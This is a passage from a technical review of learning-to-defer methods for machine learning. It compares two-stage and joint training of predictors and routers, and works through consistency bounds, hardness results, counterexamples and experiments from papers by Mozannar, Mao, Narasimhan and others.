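The most practical reason to train the predictor first is that developers often can't retrain it, because it is closed or too expensive to retrain, but they may be able to adapt the expert instead. In *Learning to Help in Multi-Class Settings*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) start from a fixed model on a device and train a server model and a router around it. They also show that training all three parts without restriction is pointless, because both models would become the same best classifier and the router would never send an input to the server, since doing so adds a penalty.

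Experts also change. A jointly trained predictor may be poor on the cases its experts used to take, so when a specialist leaves, the developers may have to retrain the predictor as well as the router. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Who Should Predict?* that their joint method can leave the classifier with high error over a large part of the data. To address this, they mix in some ordinary cross-entropy so that the classifier also learns from deferred cases. However, the mixed loss no longer has the original's guarantee of finding a perfect predictor and router when the model class contains them.

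Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) object that learning to defer often requires a human prediction for every training case, and that it doesn't deal with changing environments or experts' limited capacity. Two-stage training can reduce the first problem, because only the router is trained on the experts' answers, but it doesn't solve the other two.

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues analyse this advantage in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*. Suppose a hospital has 99,000 cases with only a diagnosis and 1,000 that also record the radiologist's answer. A joint method that needs complete records learns both the predictor and the router from the 1,000, while a staged method can learn the predictor from the 99,000 and use the 1,000 for the router. In the paper's error bounds for the staged method, the term for the complexity of the predictor's class depends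 on the 99,000 cases. For many classes this term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so here it would be about ten times smaller than with the joint method.

The proposition assumes that the class contains the best possible classifier, and in that case joint training has no advantage. It therefore doesn't show how much expert data would make joint training preferable when the class lacks that classifier. In the paper's experiment on CIFAR-10, staged training did better when few images had expert answers. A joint method that first trained its classifier on the images without expert answers narrowed the gap, but it still did worse than staged training when expert answers were scarcest.

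### How large the gap can be

The same paper also gives bounds on the gap between the two approaches when data are unlimited. They use the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with an intercept, it is the number of features plus one. If the predictor's class has VC dimension $d_H$ and the router's class has $d_R$, the theorem states that

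$$\frac{1}{d_H+1} \;\le\; \Delta(d_H,d_R) \;\le\; \frac{d_R}{d_H}.$$

Here Δ is the extra error of staged training under the worst data distribution and expert, minimized over pairs of classes. The theorem covers two labels, one expert and no fee, and assumes that each stage exactly minimizes its true expected error.

The smallest case shows where the lower bound comes from. The predictor answers 1 for every input above an adjustable threshold and 0 below it, so its VC dimension is 1. Only two inputs occur, and the true answer is 1 for the lower input and 0 for the higher one. No threshold gets both right. If the lower input is slightly more common, the first stage gets that one right and the higher one wrong. If the expert does the same, no router can help, and the system errs almost half the time. A joint method would get the higher input right, leave the lower one to the expert and make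 no errors. The gap is arbitrarily close to 1/2, which is 1/(1 + 1).

The more capacity the predictor has, the smaller the share of cases it must get wrong. For a linear classifier on 98 features, the same construction uses 100 points and gives a gap of about one percentage point.

The lower bound holds for fewer pairs of classes than the paper claims. The proof takes $d_H + 1$ points that the predictor class can't label correctly together, and assumes that it can label any $d_H$ of them correctly. The VC dimension doesn't guarantee this. For example, consider a class that can label $d$ particular points in any way but labels all others 0. Its VC dimension is $d$, but its most accurate member is the best in the class at every point, so staged training loses nothing. The bound holds for linear classifiers, because points in general position have the required property.

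Charusaie and colleagues take the upper bound to mean that the gap shrinks when the predictor's class is much richer than the router's. However, they prove it with one unusual pair of classes, whose functions output 1 on at most a fixed number of points and 0 everywhere else. On continuous measurements, where no exact value has positive probability, all these predictors have the same error as one that always outputs 0, so training cannot reduce it. Δ refers to the most favourable classes, so one such pair is enough for the proof, but the bound doesn't apply in general to linear models or neural networks.

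The better evidence that predictor capacity narrows the gap comes from an experiment on CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the other five. The advantage of joint training shrank as the predictor grew and the router stayed the same size. The jointly trained and two-stage systems also used different deferral methods, so the difference in accuracy wasn't due only to the order of training.

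### Finding the best pair

A classifier and router that together make no errors may be very hard to find, even when they exist. Mozannar and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier and a linear router with two labels and one expert. Unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2 by any fixed margin, even when some linear pair makes no errors. Always predicting the more common label already achieves an error of at most 1/2. Without deferral, linear programming finds a perfect linear classifier in polynomial time whenever one exists.

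The proof uses an expert who always answers 0. Suppose the true answer is 1 only for points on the positive side of both of two planes. A classifier that uses the first plane makes no errors if the router defers every point on the negative side of the second to the expert. Finding this classifier and router therefore means finding both planes from the labelled points, which earlier researchers had proved hard.

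This result is sometimes used as a reason to avoid joint training, but it also applies to staged training, because the theorem covers any fast method that outputs two linear functions. Given the right classifier, a linear program could find the router, because each case that only one party gets right must lie on a known side of the router's boundary. The hard part is finding that classifier, and an ordinary first stage doesn't search for it.

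For moderately sized problems, Mozannar and colleagues find the pair of classifier and router with the lowest training error by mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear objective with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Let $t_i$ be 1 if the classifier errs on case $i$, and $r_i$ be 1 if the router defers it. The classifier contributes an error only when $(1-r_i)t_i = 1$. This product isn't linear, but for values of 0 and 1 it equals $\max(0, t_i - r_i)$, which linear constraints can express. The method assumes that the best pair leaves some margin between the training points and both decision boundaries. With 1,000 cases and 30 features, the program has 2,000 binary variables and 1,060 continuous ones. Developers can also cap deferrals or require equal error rates across two groups.

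On synthetic data with 1,000 training cases and no perfect pair, the lowest possible test error was 7.5%. The exact program reached 11.2%, a new surrogate loss from the same paper reached 17.8%, and the best earlier method reached 21.4%. On data that did allow a perfect pair, the exact program and the new surrogate came close to zero error. None of the earlier methods did, including those that train both parts together, so joint training does not guarantee a good pair.

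When the expert is right, the new surrogate lets the model either fit the label or defer without penalty. It isn't convex, so gradient descent may stop at a local minimum. No convex loss can be guaranteed to find the perfect linear pair, because that would contradict the hardness theorem. On CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, this surrogate beat the second-best method by 0.8 percentage points on average. On the real data sets it was competitive with the best baseline, a weaker result than one might expect from the synthetic tests.

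### Different methods called "two-stage"

Researchers use "two-stage" and "post-hoc" loosely. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) applies both terms to a router trained after its predictor. Other papers also use them for methods that keep changing the predictor. A team with a closed model cannot use those methods.

Okati and colleagues alternate between choosing which cases the model should handle and training it on them. They start with a model trained on all cases. In each round, they rank the training cases by the model's loss minus the human's, keep those where the difference is lowest, and train the model further on only those. The cap on deferrals sets the minimum number they must keep. The ranking uses the true answers, which aren't available for new cases, so after the last round they train a separate model to imitate the resulting deferral decisions.

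Under mild conditions, each round lowers the loss. For convex losses that meet some further conditions, the paper also claims to guarantee global convergence. But the theorem only places the limit within some distance of the optimum, and more rounds don't reduce that distance. Alternation also doesn't improve the system in the example with A and B, where it stays at 0.25. The method is closer to joint training than to training with a frozen predictor.

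**Post-hoc correction.** Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, started from a defect in joint losses, which also reward the model for giving probability to wrong labels when the expert charges a fee. Suppose there are 100 classes, the fee is 0.20, the true label is certain and the expert is wrong. With the version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss that the paper analyses, the ideal model gives the true label a probability of only 0.057, and each wrong label 0.0095. With no fee, these would be 1 and 0. The true label still ranks first, so the loss is Bayes-consistent, but a model trained on limited data can easily confuse labels with such similar scores. In the experiments with high fees, joint training did worse than training the small model normally and never deferring.

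Their simpler remedy estimates the probability $\pi_y(x)$ of each label and the expert's error probability $\epsilon(x)$, and defers when

$$1-\max_y \pi_y(x) \;\ge\; \epsilon(x)+\beta,$$

where β is the fee. Rules of this kind are called plug-in rules, because they put estimates into the formula for the best decision. The developers can change the fee without retraining anything. In the paper, however, one network learns both estimates, so the expert's answers can influence the features that the classifier uses.

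The other remedy freezes the classifier and trains only a router score $r(x)$, which is positive when the system should defer. Using $c_0$ for the predictor's cost and $c_1$ for the expert's, including the fee, the loss is

$$c_0(x,y)\,\phi(r(x)) + c_1(x,y)\,\phi(-r(x)), \qquad \phi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}).$$

At the minimum, the score gives a deferral probability equal to the predictor's expected cost divided by the sum of both expected costs. In the opening example, the expected costs are 0.30 for the predictor and 0.25 for expert 1, so the probability is 0.545 and the system defers. Training the router worked better than the plug-in rule on synthetic data with linear models, which estimate probabilities poorly, but the plug-in rule was slightly better on the image data sets.

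The standard two-stage procedure trains a router on top of a frozen predictor, and Mao and colleagues give two versions of it. In one, the predictor's highest score also serves as the score for not deferring, so the second stage learns only the experts' scores. The other takes the deferral function from a separate class of functions. Such a router can be very small. The routers in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) have hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, and their only inputs are the frozen model's ten highest probabilities, its predicted class and the entropy of its probabilities.

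### Do post-hoc methods work with an ordinary pretrained predictor?

In the 2023 two-stage paper, Mao and colleagues write that post-hoc approaches, including those of Okati and colleagues and Narasimhan and colleagues, "do not apply" when a predictor trained with a standard loss is already available. But in the multi-task paper, Montreuil and colleagues credit Narasimhan and colleagues as the first to formalise the two-stage setting.

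Mao and colleagues are right about the full alternating algorithm, since it retrains the predictor in every round. (They also describe it as fitting a rejector in every round, whereas Okati and colleagues fit theirs once, at the end.)

Their claim is only partly right about the post-hoc paper. The procedures that Narasimhan and colleagues describe and test do begin with a deferral loss at zero fee rather than an ordinary pretrained classifier. But the router loss above uses only the costs of the classifier's answers, and the paper states that it gives a calibrated deferral rule "for any base classifier". The paper's error bound adds the classifier's excess error to a function of the router's excess surrogate loss, and it sets no condition on how the classifier was trained. A developer could therefore use this loss with an ordinary pretrained model.

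The credit from Montreuil and colleagues is fair for a single expert, since with one expert and the logistic loss, the surrogate in their own multi-task paper reduces to exactly the router loss above. Their use of "first" is more doubtful, because Okati and colleagues had already proved which deferral rule is best for any fixed model in 2021, and Charusaie and colleagues wrote out the two training steps as formal optimisation problems in 2022.

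Narasimhan and colleagues only sketch a method for several experts. It trains one deferral function per expert, goes through the experts in a fixed order, and stops at the first one whose function does not defer further. The 2023 paper by Mao and colleagues introduced the loss for choosing directly among several experts, along with consistency bounds.

### A comparison of training schedules on Fashion-MNIST

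*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* compares training schedules on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The paper's loss has separate parts for the classifier and for each expert's chance of being right. Its mean accuracies were:

| Training | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| One shared network, trained jointly | 0.9585–0.9593 |
| Separate networks, trained jointly | 0.9546–0.9557 |
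| Separate networks, predictor first | less than 0.001 from joint training |
| An earlier predictor-rejector method | 0.9036–0.9118 |

With separate networks, the order of training should make almost no difference. The loss is a sum of two terms that share no parameters, so minimising the sum is the same as minimising each term alone. The experts' answers never affect the predictor, even when the two networks train at the same time. The difference of under 0.001 confirms that the order barely matters here, but it isn't evidence against the argument for joint training, because neither schedule lets the predictor specialise in the cases that the experts handle badly.

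The shared network gained about 0.4 percentage points. The experts' answers affect the features that both parts use, but the classifier's own loss term still gives every image equal weight. The gain therefore seems to come from better features rather than from a predictor that leaves some cases to the experts.

The earlier predictor-rejector method scored four to five points lower than the separate networks. The training schedule is unlikely to explain this difference, since varying it changed accuracy by less than 0.001. The choice of loss and the form of the router are more plausible causes.

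For a team with a pretrained model, the study supports only the conclusion that training the predictor first and then freezing it does no worse than training both parts at once, if the router has its own network and the loss splits in this way. The study can't show what the team loses by not adapting the predictor to its experts. Its networks were also trained on the task at hand, so it doesn't cover large general models, whose errors on a new task may follow a different pattern.

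Another experiment in the paper does use a frozen pretrained network, with new linear layers for the classifier and for human annotators of CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy rose from about 0.89 for the classifier alone to 0.962 with deferral. Deferral can evidently work well on frozen features, but this experiment doesn't show how much freezing reduces accuracy either, because it had no version in which the whole network continued to learn. Researchers could measure this by freezing one copy of a pretrained model and fine-tuning another with a loss that lets the experts' answers change what the predictor learns.

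## Training the deferral rule for classification

Once developers have frozen the predictor, fitting the router is itself a classification problem. The input is the case, and the classes are the agents, numbered 0 for the predictor and 1 to *J* for the experts. An ordinary example has one true class, but here several agents or none may be right, and some charge a fee. In 2023 Mao and colleagues reduced this problem to ordinary multiclass training with a weight on each agent. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Mao and colleagues changed the weights because training with the earlier ones can fail to find a perfect router even when one exists.

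### A weighted loss over the agents

Let the weight of an agent on a case be 1 minus its cost, $w_j(x,y) = 1 - c_j(x,y)$. The predictor's weight is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because the router picks exactly one agent, the deferral loss is

$$L_{\text{def}}(r,x,y) = \sum_{j=0}^{J} w_j(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)\neq j\} + \Big(1-\sum_{j=0}^{J} w_j(x,y)\Big).$$

The term in parentheses doesn't depend on the router, so training can ignore it. The rest is a weighted sum of classification errors, in which the router pays $w_j$ for not choosing agent *j*. The 2023 loss replaces each indicator with a smooth multiclass loss $\ell(r,x,j)$, which is small when agent *j* has a clearly higher score than the others:

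$$L_h(r,x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{h(x)=y\}\,\ell(r,x,0) + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(1-c_j(x,y)\right)\ell(r,x,j).$$

With the logistic loss, $\ell(r,x,j) = -\log p_j(x)$, this loss is the logarithmic surrogate from the first section. Mao and colleagues also derive the loss for three other choices of $\ell$. One of them, the mean absolute error $1-p_j(x)$, has quite different properties from the logistic loss.

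### Where the predictor's score comes from

The router compares scores, so agent 0 needs one too. In the score-based form, its score is the predictor's own highest class score, $r(x,0)=\max_y h(x,y)$. In the form with a separate router, agent 0 always has a score of zero. (The paper reverses the signs in this form, so that the lowest score wins, but the decisions are the same.)

Suppose expert 1's score should be 0.134 above the predictor's highest class score at two inputs, where the highest class scores are 6 and 2. A score-based router has to produce 6.134 and 2.134, while a separate router has to produce 0.134 both times, so its function is easier to learn.

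The score-based form uses the predictor's confidence directly. If an expert's score is the same constant everywhere, the system defers whenever the predictor's highest score falls below that constant. With a separate router, a constant score would send every case to the same agent. But the raw score can be a poor measure of confidence. Adding 5 to all of the predictor's class scores changes neither its answers nor its probabilities, but every expert's score must then be 5 higher for the system to defer the same cases. If the predictor is a closed model that returns only an answer, developers have no class scores and must set the reference score to zero.

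### The router's probabilities are not accuracies

Write $\bar w_j(x)$ for the average weight of agent *j* at input *x*. With the logistic loss, the expected surrogate loss there is $-\sum_j \bar w_j(x)\log p_j(x)$. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one agent to another can't lower the loss, so the ratio $\bar w_j(x)/p_j(x)$ must be the same for every agent. The probabilities add up to 1, which gives

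$$p_j^*(x) = \frac{\bar w_j(x)}{\sum_{k=0}^{J}\bar w_k(x)}.$$

Suppose there are no fees and, on some input, the predictor is right with probability 0.7, expert 1 with probability 0.8 and expert 2 with probability 0.6. Dividing each of these by their sum, 2.1, gives the optimal router probabilities of 0.333, 0.381 and 0.286. The router correctly picks expert 1, but its probability for that expert, 0.381, is less than half of the expert's accuracy.

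Agents with accuracies of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.30 would produce the same three numbers. Suppose expert 1 later starts charging 0.07. In the original example, expert 1 is still the best choice because its accuracy is 0.10 higher than the predictor's. With the lower accuracies, the difference is only 0.05, so the predictor should answer. The router's probabilities alone therefore aren't enough to choose the right agent. But they preserve the ratios between the agents' accuracies, so a developer with a reliable estimate of the predictor's accuracy at that input could recover the others. If that estimate is 0.7, expert 1's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.381/0.333 = 0.8.

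### The consistency bound

Bayes-consistency describes what happens in the limit, when training searches over all functions. A consistency bound applies to a specific class $\mathcal{R}$ of routers and to a router that has not reached the minimum. For a frozen predictor, it has the form

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(r)-\mathcal{E}^*_{\text{def}}(\mathcal{R})+M_{\text{def}}(\mathcal{R}) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(\mathcal{E}_L(r)-\mathcal{E}^*_L(\mathcal{R})+M_L(\mathcal{R})\big)$$

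for every router in the class and every distribution of cases. The starred terms are the best expected losses within the class, and each *M* is the minimizability gap of the corresponding loss. The function Γ never decreases and is zero at zero. The left side is the excess deferral loss, which developers care about, and the right side depends on the excess surrogate loss, which training reduces. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains all functions, both gaps are zero and the bound implies Bayes-consistency.

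The 2023 theorem covers both stages. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the excess surrogate losses of the first and second stage, each with its gap included. Let $\underline w_j$ and $\overline w_j$ be lower and upper bounds on expert *j*'s weight over all cases. Then

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(h,r)-B_{\text{point}} \;\le\; \Gamma_1(\varepsilon_1) + \Big(1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\overline w_j\Big)\,\Gamma_2\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\sum_{j=1}^{J}\underline w_j}\right).$$

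The first term on the right accounts for the frozen predictor's share of the excess, and the second for the router's. With the logistic loss in both stages, Γ₁(*t*) = Γ₂(*t*) = √(2*t*). This requires the router class to use the same set of functions for every expert's score and to let those scores take any real value. Linear models with an intercept and the usual neural networks meet both conditions.

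Mao and colleagues had to change an existing argument to prove the square-root bound for the router. Earlier proofs compared a classifier with one whose scores had been shifted by a well-chosen amount, but such an amount may not exist when agent 0's score is fixed. The new proof exchanges probability only between the best agent and the one the router chose. Agent 0's probability can still change because it also depends on the experts' scores. If $q_j$ is agent $j$'s weight divided by the sum of the weights, choosing agent $k$ over the best agent $b$ has an excess logistic loss of at least $(q_b-q_k)^2/2$.

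Squaring makes small differences much smaller. In the example with accuracies of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, a router that narrowly prefers the predictor to expert 1 can have a surrogate loss only 0.0033 above the minimum, even though its deferral loss is 0.10 above the minimum. The minimum surrogate loss is about 2.29, so a developer watching the training loss would have to notice a difference of roughly 0.15% without knowing the minimum.

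#### When the bound becomes infinite

The factor outside Γ₂ contains the upper bounds on the weights, and the denominator contains the lower bounds. The paper distinguishes them only by a line above or below the letter, but its proof shows which bound goes where.

An expert who charges no fee but is sometimes wrong has a cost of 1 on some cases, so the lower bound on that expert's weight is zero. If every expert is like this, the denominator is zero and the bound for the logistic loss is infinite. Such experts are the most natural case, and the paper's first experiments use them. Charging a fee on top of the full cost of an error doesn't help, because some weights become negative, and the theorem assumes they lie between 0 and 1.

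The problem comes from the last step of the proof and is easy to repair. At each input, let *W* be the sum of the average weights and *e* the router's excess surrogate loss. The proof shows that the excess deferral loss there is at most $W\sqrt{2e/W}$. It then replaces the *W* outside the root with its upper bound and the *W* inside with its lower bound. Simplifying first gives $\sqrt{2We}$, which needs only the upper bound. Averaging over inputs, the router's regret satisfies

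$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(h,r)-B_{\text{frozen}}(h) \;\le\; \sqrt{2\Big(1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\overline w_j\Big)\varepsilon_2}\;\le\;\sqrt{2(J+1)\,\varepsilon_2}.$$

This bound is finite even when every expert is free and fallible, though it still requires nonnegative weights. At the single input in the example, *W* is 2.1 and $\sqrt{2We}$ is 0.118, compared with a true excess of 0.10, so the repaired inequality is fairly tight there. The guarantee remains demanding for a whole system. With two experts, guaranteeing a regret below 0.01 requires an excess surrogate loss of about 0.000017, and halving the guaranteed regret requires dividing the excess surrogate loss by four.

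The mean absolute error avoids the problem even in the published theorem, because its Γ₂ is linear, (*J* + 1)*t*, and the constants cancel. However, it is harder to minimise. If the only agent with a positive weight has a probability of 0.01, the logistic loss changes with that agent's score at a rate of 0.99, but the mean absolute error changes at a rate of only 0.0099. Gradient descent may therefore barely move from a bad starting point.

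### Realizable consistency

A consistency bound can leave a gap even when the class contains a perfect router, so researchers also ask for realizable consistency. A surrogate has this property for a given class if minimising it over the class gives zero deferral loss whenever some member of the class has zero deferral loss. Mozannar and colleagues define the property for a predictor and a router together. In two-stage training, it can also refer to the router alone, with the predictor frozen.

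Neither form of consistency implies the other. According to Mao and colleagues, Madras and colleagues' loss is realizable-consistent but not Bayes-consistent, while Mozannar and Sontag's is Bayes-consistent but not realizable-consistent. Mozannar and colleagues designed a realizable-consistent loss in 2023 but could not determine whether it was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) settled that question in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* and found one-stage losses with both properties for general costs.

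#### The 2023 theorem for constant costs

The two-stage paper also claims realizable consistency, but only for constant costs, $c_j(x,y)=\beta_j$. These costs include the cost of consulting an expert but not the cost of the expert's mistakes.

If every deferral adds to the loss, a system with zero loss never defers, and its predictor never errs. If deferring to one of the experts never adds to the loss, sending every case to that expert gives zero loss. Either way, a single agent can answer everything, so the theorem covers only problems that need no routing.

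The proof also relies on a false claim, that the surrogate loss goes to zero when the scores of a router that never defers are multiplied by an ever larger factor. Each expert has a weight of 1 − β_j in the loss, and the logistic loss on an expert grows without limit as that expert's probability goes to zero. For example, with a perfect predictor with score 0 and one expert with β_1 = 0.25 and score −10, the surrogate loss is 7.50. Its minimum is 1.20, which occurs when the predictor has probability 0.571 and the expert 0.429.

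With positive prices, the conclusion still holds if the first stage has found a perfect predictor and a separate router can give each expert a constant score. Every input then has the same weights, and with the best constant scores the router never defers. The theorem requires only that the class be closed under scaling, meaning that it contains every multiple of each of its functions, and this condition is not enough.

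A linear router without an intercept is a counterexample. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with probability 0.495, and (−3, 1) with probability 0.01, and keep the perfect predictor and the price of 0.25. The score −*x*₁ − 4*x*₂ is negative at all three points, so a router using it never defers and has zero loss. But minimising the logistic surrogate gives the third point a score of about +0.43, so the system defers there unnecessarily and incurs a loss.

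### When two agents are right on the same case

Constant costs leave out the purpose of most deferral systems, which is to avoid errors. When costs include the experts' errors, the logistic version of the 2023 loss can miss a perfect router in its class. Suppose there is one free expert, the inputs are single numbers, and the router's score for the expert is a straight line in *x*:

| Input | Share of cases | Who is right | Score from *x* − 0.5 | Score from minimising the 2023 loss |
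|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Predictor only | −0.5 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 10% | Expert only | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 80% | Both | 9.5 | 0.01 |

A positive score means deferral, so the line *x* − 0.5 routes every case correctly. The line that minimises the 2023 loss leaves input 1 to the predictor, which gets it wrong, so the deferral loss is 0.10. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact proportions.

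The error comes from the cases at input 10, where either agent is acceptable. Both agents have a weight of 1 there, so the logistic loss is lowest when their probabilities are equal and the score is zero. A line that is near zero at 10 and changes sign between 0 and 1 must be nearly flat, so it does little to reduce the loss at 0 and 1.

For two agents, Mao and colleagues instead weight each agent by the cost of the other. With the logistic loss, this gives

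$$c_0(x,y)\log\!\left(1+e^{r(x,0)-r(x,1)}\right)+c_1(x,y)\log\!\left(1+e^{r(x,1)-r(x,0)}\right).$$

When both agents are right at no fee, both weights are zero and the case has no effect on training. In the table, this removes input 10, and minimising the loss gives a line that crosses zero between 0 and 1.

This is the router loss that Narasimhan and colleagues proposed in 2022, written with two scores instead of one. The 2025 paper adds a proof that the loss is realizable-consistent for any router class closed under scaling. The proof multiplies a perfect router's scores by a growing factor. This router always chooses an agent with zero cost, so one term of the loss is zero and the other shrinks towards zero, which makes the lowest possible surrogate loss zero. The surrogate divided by log 2 is never smaller than the deferral loss, so a router that brings the surrogate to zero also brings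 the deferral loss to zero.

The guarantee of realizable consistency in the second stage applies only if a perfect router exists for the frozen predictor. In the previous section's example with a threshold predictor, no such router existed after ordinary first-stage training, so the guarantee would not have helped.

The paper's consistency bound for two agents has the same weakness as the 2023 bound. Its denominator contains the lower bounds on the two costs, and both are zero if each agent is sometimes right at no fee. The same cancellation removes the problem for the logistic loss.

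### Three or more agents

For more agents, the 2025 loss gives agent *j* the weight

$$v_j(x,y) = \sum_{k\neq j} c_k(x,y) - (J-1) = w_j(x,y) + \Big(1-\sum_{k=0}^{J} w_k(x,y)\Big).$$

The second expression shows how it relates to the 2023 loss. On each case, the new loss adds the same number to every agent's old weight. For a predictor and two free experts, the weights are as follows:

| Who is right | 2023 weights (predictor, expert 1, expert 2) | 2025 weights |
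|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Expert 1 only | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Predictor and expert 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, −1 |
| Everybody | 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1 |

Negative weights make the logistic version unusable. In the third row, the loss is the logarithm of expert 2's probability, so it falls without limit as that probability goes to zero. The theorems therefore assume that no weight is negative. The realizability theorem requires that at most one agent be right on each case, and with costs of 0 and 1, the condition for the consistency bound is equivalent.

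Mao and colleagues call these assumptions natural, but they rule out most systems a developer would want to build. If at most one agent is ever right, the agents' accuracies can't add up to more than 1, but in the earlier example they add up to 2.1. The condition suits narrow specialists with separate domains, such as one that recognises only vehicles and another only animals, but not a small language model backed by two larger ones, since all three will often be right on the same question.

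Under the same assumption that at most one agent can be right, the new loss also has no advantage over the old one in realizable consistency. If a perfect router exists, at least one agent is right in every case, so under this assumption exactly one is. The table shows that the 2023 and 2025 weights are identical in such cases. The proof therefore also applies to the 2023 logistic loss if the router can rescale all its scores.

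Developers could avoid negative weights by adding a constant to every agent's cost, which doesn't change which agent has the lowest cost. Adding 0.5 to all three costs makes each agent's new weight the sum of the other two agents' original costs, which is never negative. But when only expert 1 is right, the other two agents now each have a weight of 1. Scaling up a perfect router's scores then increases the logistic loss, so the argument for realizable consistency fails.

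The mean absolute error offers a way around the restriction. With $\ell = 1-p_j$, the 2023 loss becomes

$$\sum_{j=0}^{J} w_j(x,y)\left(1-p_j(x)\right) = \sum_{j=0}^{J} c_j(x,y)\,p_j(x) + \Big(\sum_{j=0}^{J} w_j(x,y)-1\Big).$$

The first sum on the right is the average cost if the system picked an agent at random using the router's probabilities. The rest doesn't depend on the router. The agent with the highest score has probability at least 1/(*J* + 1), so the deferral loss is at most *J* + 1 times this average cost. If a perfect separate router exists and its scores don't tie, scaling them up brings the average cost to zero. Every router that attains this minimum therefore has zero deferral loss, no matter how many agents are right on each case.

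The 2025 paper says that the realizable consistency of the 2023 losses doesn't extend to costs based on classification error. That is correct for the logistic loss but seems too broad for the whole family, because the mean absolute error loss does have the property. However, this loss is non-convex and has very small gradients where the router is confidently wrong.

When the weights are nonnegative, the 2025 consistency bound has no denominator that could be zero. The bound uses Γ(*t*) = 2√*t* for the logistic version with costs of 0 and 1. For the mean absolute error, Γ is linear and its slope is the number of agents.

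### Faster guarantees when ties are rare

The square root describes a worst case, in which two agents are almost equally good on many inputs. Mao and colleagues derive better bounds for distributions where such near-ties are rare. Let γ(*x*) be the difference in expected cost between the best agent at *x* and the next best. The Tsybakov noise condition, which the paper adapts from ordinary classification, requires

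$$P\left(\gamma(X)\le t\right)\le B\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}\quad\text{for all } t>0,$$

where *B* is a positive constant and α lies between 0 and 1, with 1 excluded. A larger α means fewer near-ties.

The reasoning starts from the fact that a router loses nothing on inputs where it picks the best agent. This allows the authors to multiply the square-root bound by the square root of the probability that the router picks a different agent. If near-ties are rare, a router with a small excess deferral loss can't differ from the best one often, which tightens the bound again. The final exponent for the logistic loss is

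$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(r)-\mathcal{E}^*_{\text{def}}(\mathcal{R}) \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon^{1/(2-\alpha)},$$

where ε is the excess surrogate loss with its gap and *C* is a constant. At α = 0 this is the usual square root. At α = 1/2 the exponent is 2/3, and as α approaches 1 the bound becomes linear. For ε = 0.0001, the three powers are 0.01, 0.0022 and 0.0001, before multiplying by the constant.

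The linear case corresponds to Massart's condition, under which the best agent's expected cost is lower than any other agent's by at least some fixed amount at almost every input. Developers can't assume this holds, because two language models of similar quality may have nearly equal expected costs on a large share of questions. The theorem also requires the router class to contain a router as good as any possible function, so it offers no direct guarantee for a small linear router on a complicated task.

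### Experiments from 2023

Mao and colleagues tested their loss on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The predictor and the router were both ResNet-4 models, which are very small image networks. The experts were larger networks of the same family, ResNet-10, ResNet-16 and ResNet-28. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system in per cent, averaged over three runs where it includes a trained router:

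| Data and fees | Predictor alone | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no fees | 70.56 | 72.63 | 75.84 | 77.68 |
| CIFAR-10, fees of 0.30 to 0.34 | 70.56 | 71.73 | 72.31 | 72.42 |
| SVHN, no fees | 91.12 | 91.85 | 92.77 | 93.30 |
| SVHN, fees of 0.10 to 0.14 | 91.12 | 91.66 | 92.05 | 92.19 |

Accuracy rose with every added expert. With three experts, the gain was 7.12 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.18 on SVHN when there was no penalty for deferring, and 1.86 and 1.07 points when there was one.

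These results show that the training procedure works, but not that the router is good. The paper compares it with no other method, because the authors knew of no established baseline for this setting. But when using an expert carries no penalty, an obvious baseline is to send every case to the largest network, which requires no training of a router. The paper doesn't report the experts' own accuracies, so readers can't tell whether this rule would have beaten 77.68% on CIFAR-10. If it would have, the router made the system less accurate than its best expert.

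The experiment also can't separate the effect of having more experts from the effect of having better ones. The networks differ in size, so the system with three experts presumably had access to a stronger one than the system with a single expert did. A fairer test of whether more experts help would add experts that are equally accurate but have different strengths.

The results for the runs with fees don't include the share of cases that the router deferred. On CIFAR-10, the fees were at least 0.30, and the best system had an error rate 1.86 percentage points lower than the predictor alone. Its total cost was therefore lower than the predictor's only if it deferred less than 0.0186/0.30, or about 6.2%, of the images. On SVHN the limit was 10.7%. We can't tell from the reported accuracies whether the routers stayed below these limits.

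### Experiments from 2025

The later paper does include a baseline, its predecessor's loss. Mao and colleagues trained ResNet-16 routers on four image data sets, with five runs for each. They used three simulated experts and added no penalty for consulting them. The first expert was right on the first 30% of the classes, the second on the next 30% and the third on the remaining 40%, and each was wrong on everything else.

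| Data set | 2023 loss | 2025 loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.92 | 93.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.99 | 68.70 |
| SVHN | 96.30 | 96.47 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.81 | 46.62 |

The figures are again system accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.24 points. The authors describe the two methods as comparable and don't claim the new loss is better on such data.

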